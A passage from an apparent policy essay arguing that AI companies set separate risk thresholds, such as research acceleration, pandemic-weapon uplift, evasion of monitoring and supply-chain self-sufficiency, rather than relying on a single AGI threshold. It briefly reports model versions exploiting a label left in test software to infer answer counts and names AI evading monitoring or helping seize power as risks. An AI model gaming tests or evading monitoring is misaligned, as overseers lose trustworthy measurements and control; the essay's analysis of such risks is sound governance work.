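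In the opposite case, a broad system barely speeds up research because compute is scarce. For example, AGI might be so expensive to run that a company can afford only a few copies. This shortage would probably not last long at a leading company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers at current costs, or 20,000 if each needed a thousand times as much compute.

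A shortage of compute for experiments could last longer. In the earlier example, unlimited labour could only double the speed of software progress. If software accounts for two-fifths of AI progress, overall progress would be at most 1.4 times as fast and would never meet Anthropic's acceleration threshold. A company could therefore have AGI by almost any definition while its research sped up only modestly.

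Anthropic's other test, whether AI could replace all its researchers, would catch this case as long as the AI cost no more than five times as much as the researchers. It would miss AGI that cost twenty times as much, even though a government might pay that for a few hundred copies. Slow research would make an intelligence explosion less likely, but those copies could still help their owner seize power or develop new weapons.

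### Using several thresholds

Analysts can set a separate threshold and response for each route to catastrophe instead of choosing one threshold for all of them. The table gives an example.

| What to look for | Route to catastrophe | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI greatly speeds up AI research or can do all of it | Safeguards and human understanding fall behind | Slow the research and bring in outside reviewers |
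| AI can help create a new pandemic weapon | A person or group uses it | Restrict access and prevent theft |
| AI can evade monitoring and isolation | People lose control of their own systems | Limit its work inside the company until controls improve |
| AI needs few people to run its supply chain | People can no longer stop AI by withdrawing their labour | Keep essential facilities under human control |

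OpenAI already works partly in this way. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that reaching the critical level for cybersecurity required stronger safeguards during development and before release. The company encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI did not have to establish that Astra was AGI or had sped up research.

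Separate responses are useful because a precaution against one danger may do nothing about another. A company that refuses to release a model makes it harder for the public to misuse, but can still let thousands of copies do research in-house. Withholding the model might even free up chips for that research.

The most obvious drawback is complexity, because every threshold needs its own tests and people who understand them. OpenAI found it difficult to decide what score on Astra's new biology tests should cause concern, and consulted 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test, partly because versions of the model had used a label the testers left in the software to infer the number of correct answers.

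More thresholds also produce more false alarms. If each of four thresholds has a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 34%. That is tolerable only if most of the responses the thresholds trigger are modest.

Any set of thresholds will also leave gaps. OpenAI concedes that benchmark thresholds can't cover every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. Testing one agent at a time can miss what hundreds of agents can do together. None of the three categories in Astra's system card includes a threshold for a small group using AI to seize power. A company could reserve the right to delay any model whose overall behaviour looked dangerous, even if it had crossed no specific threshold. This would bring back some of the vagueness of AGI, but only as a backup to the thresholds.

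People may also disagree about which threshold will come first and therefore where to spend money. Each threshold has its own response, so they can respond to a crossing without settling this, but they still have to decide what to prepare in advance, especially if safeguards take years to build. Somebody who shares Lee's forecast would reasonably spend little on preparing for self-sufficient AI today, while somebody who shares Cotra's would start now. They could still agree to track how many people it takes to run a chip factory, which would cost very little and would eventually show whose forecast was closer.
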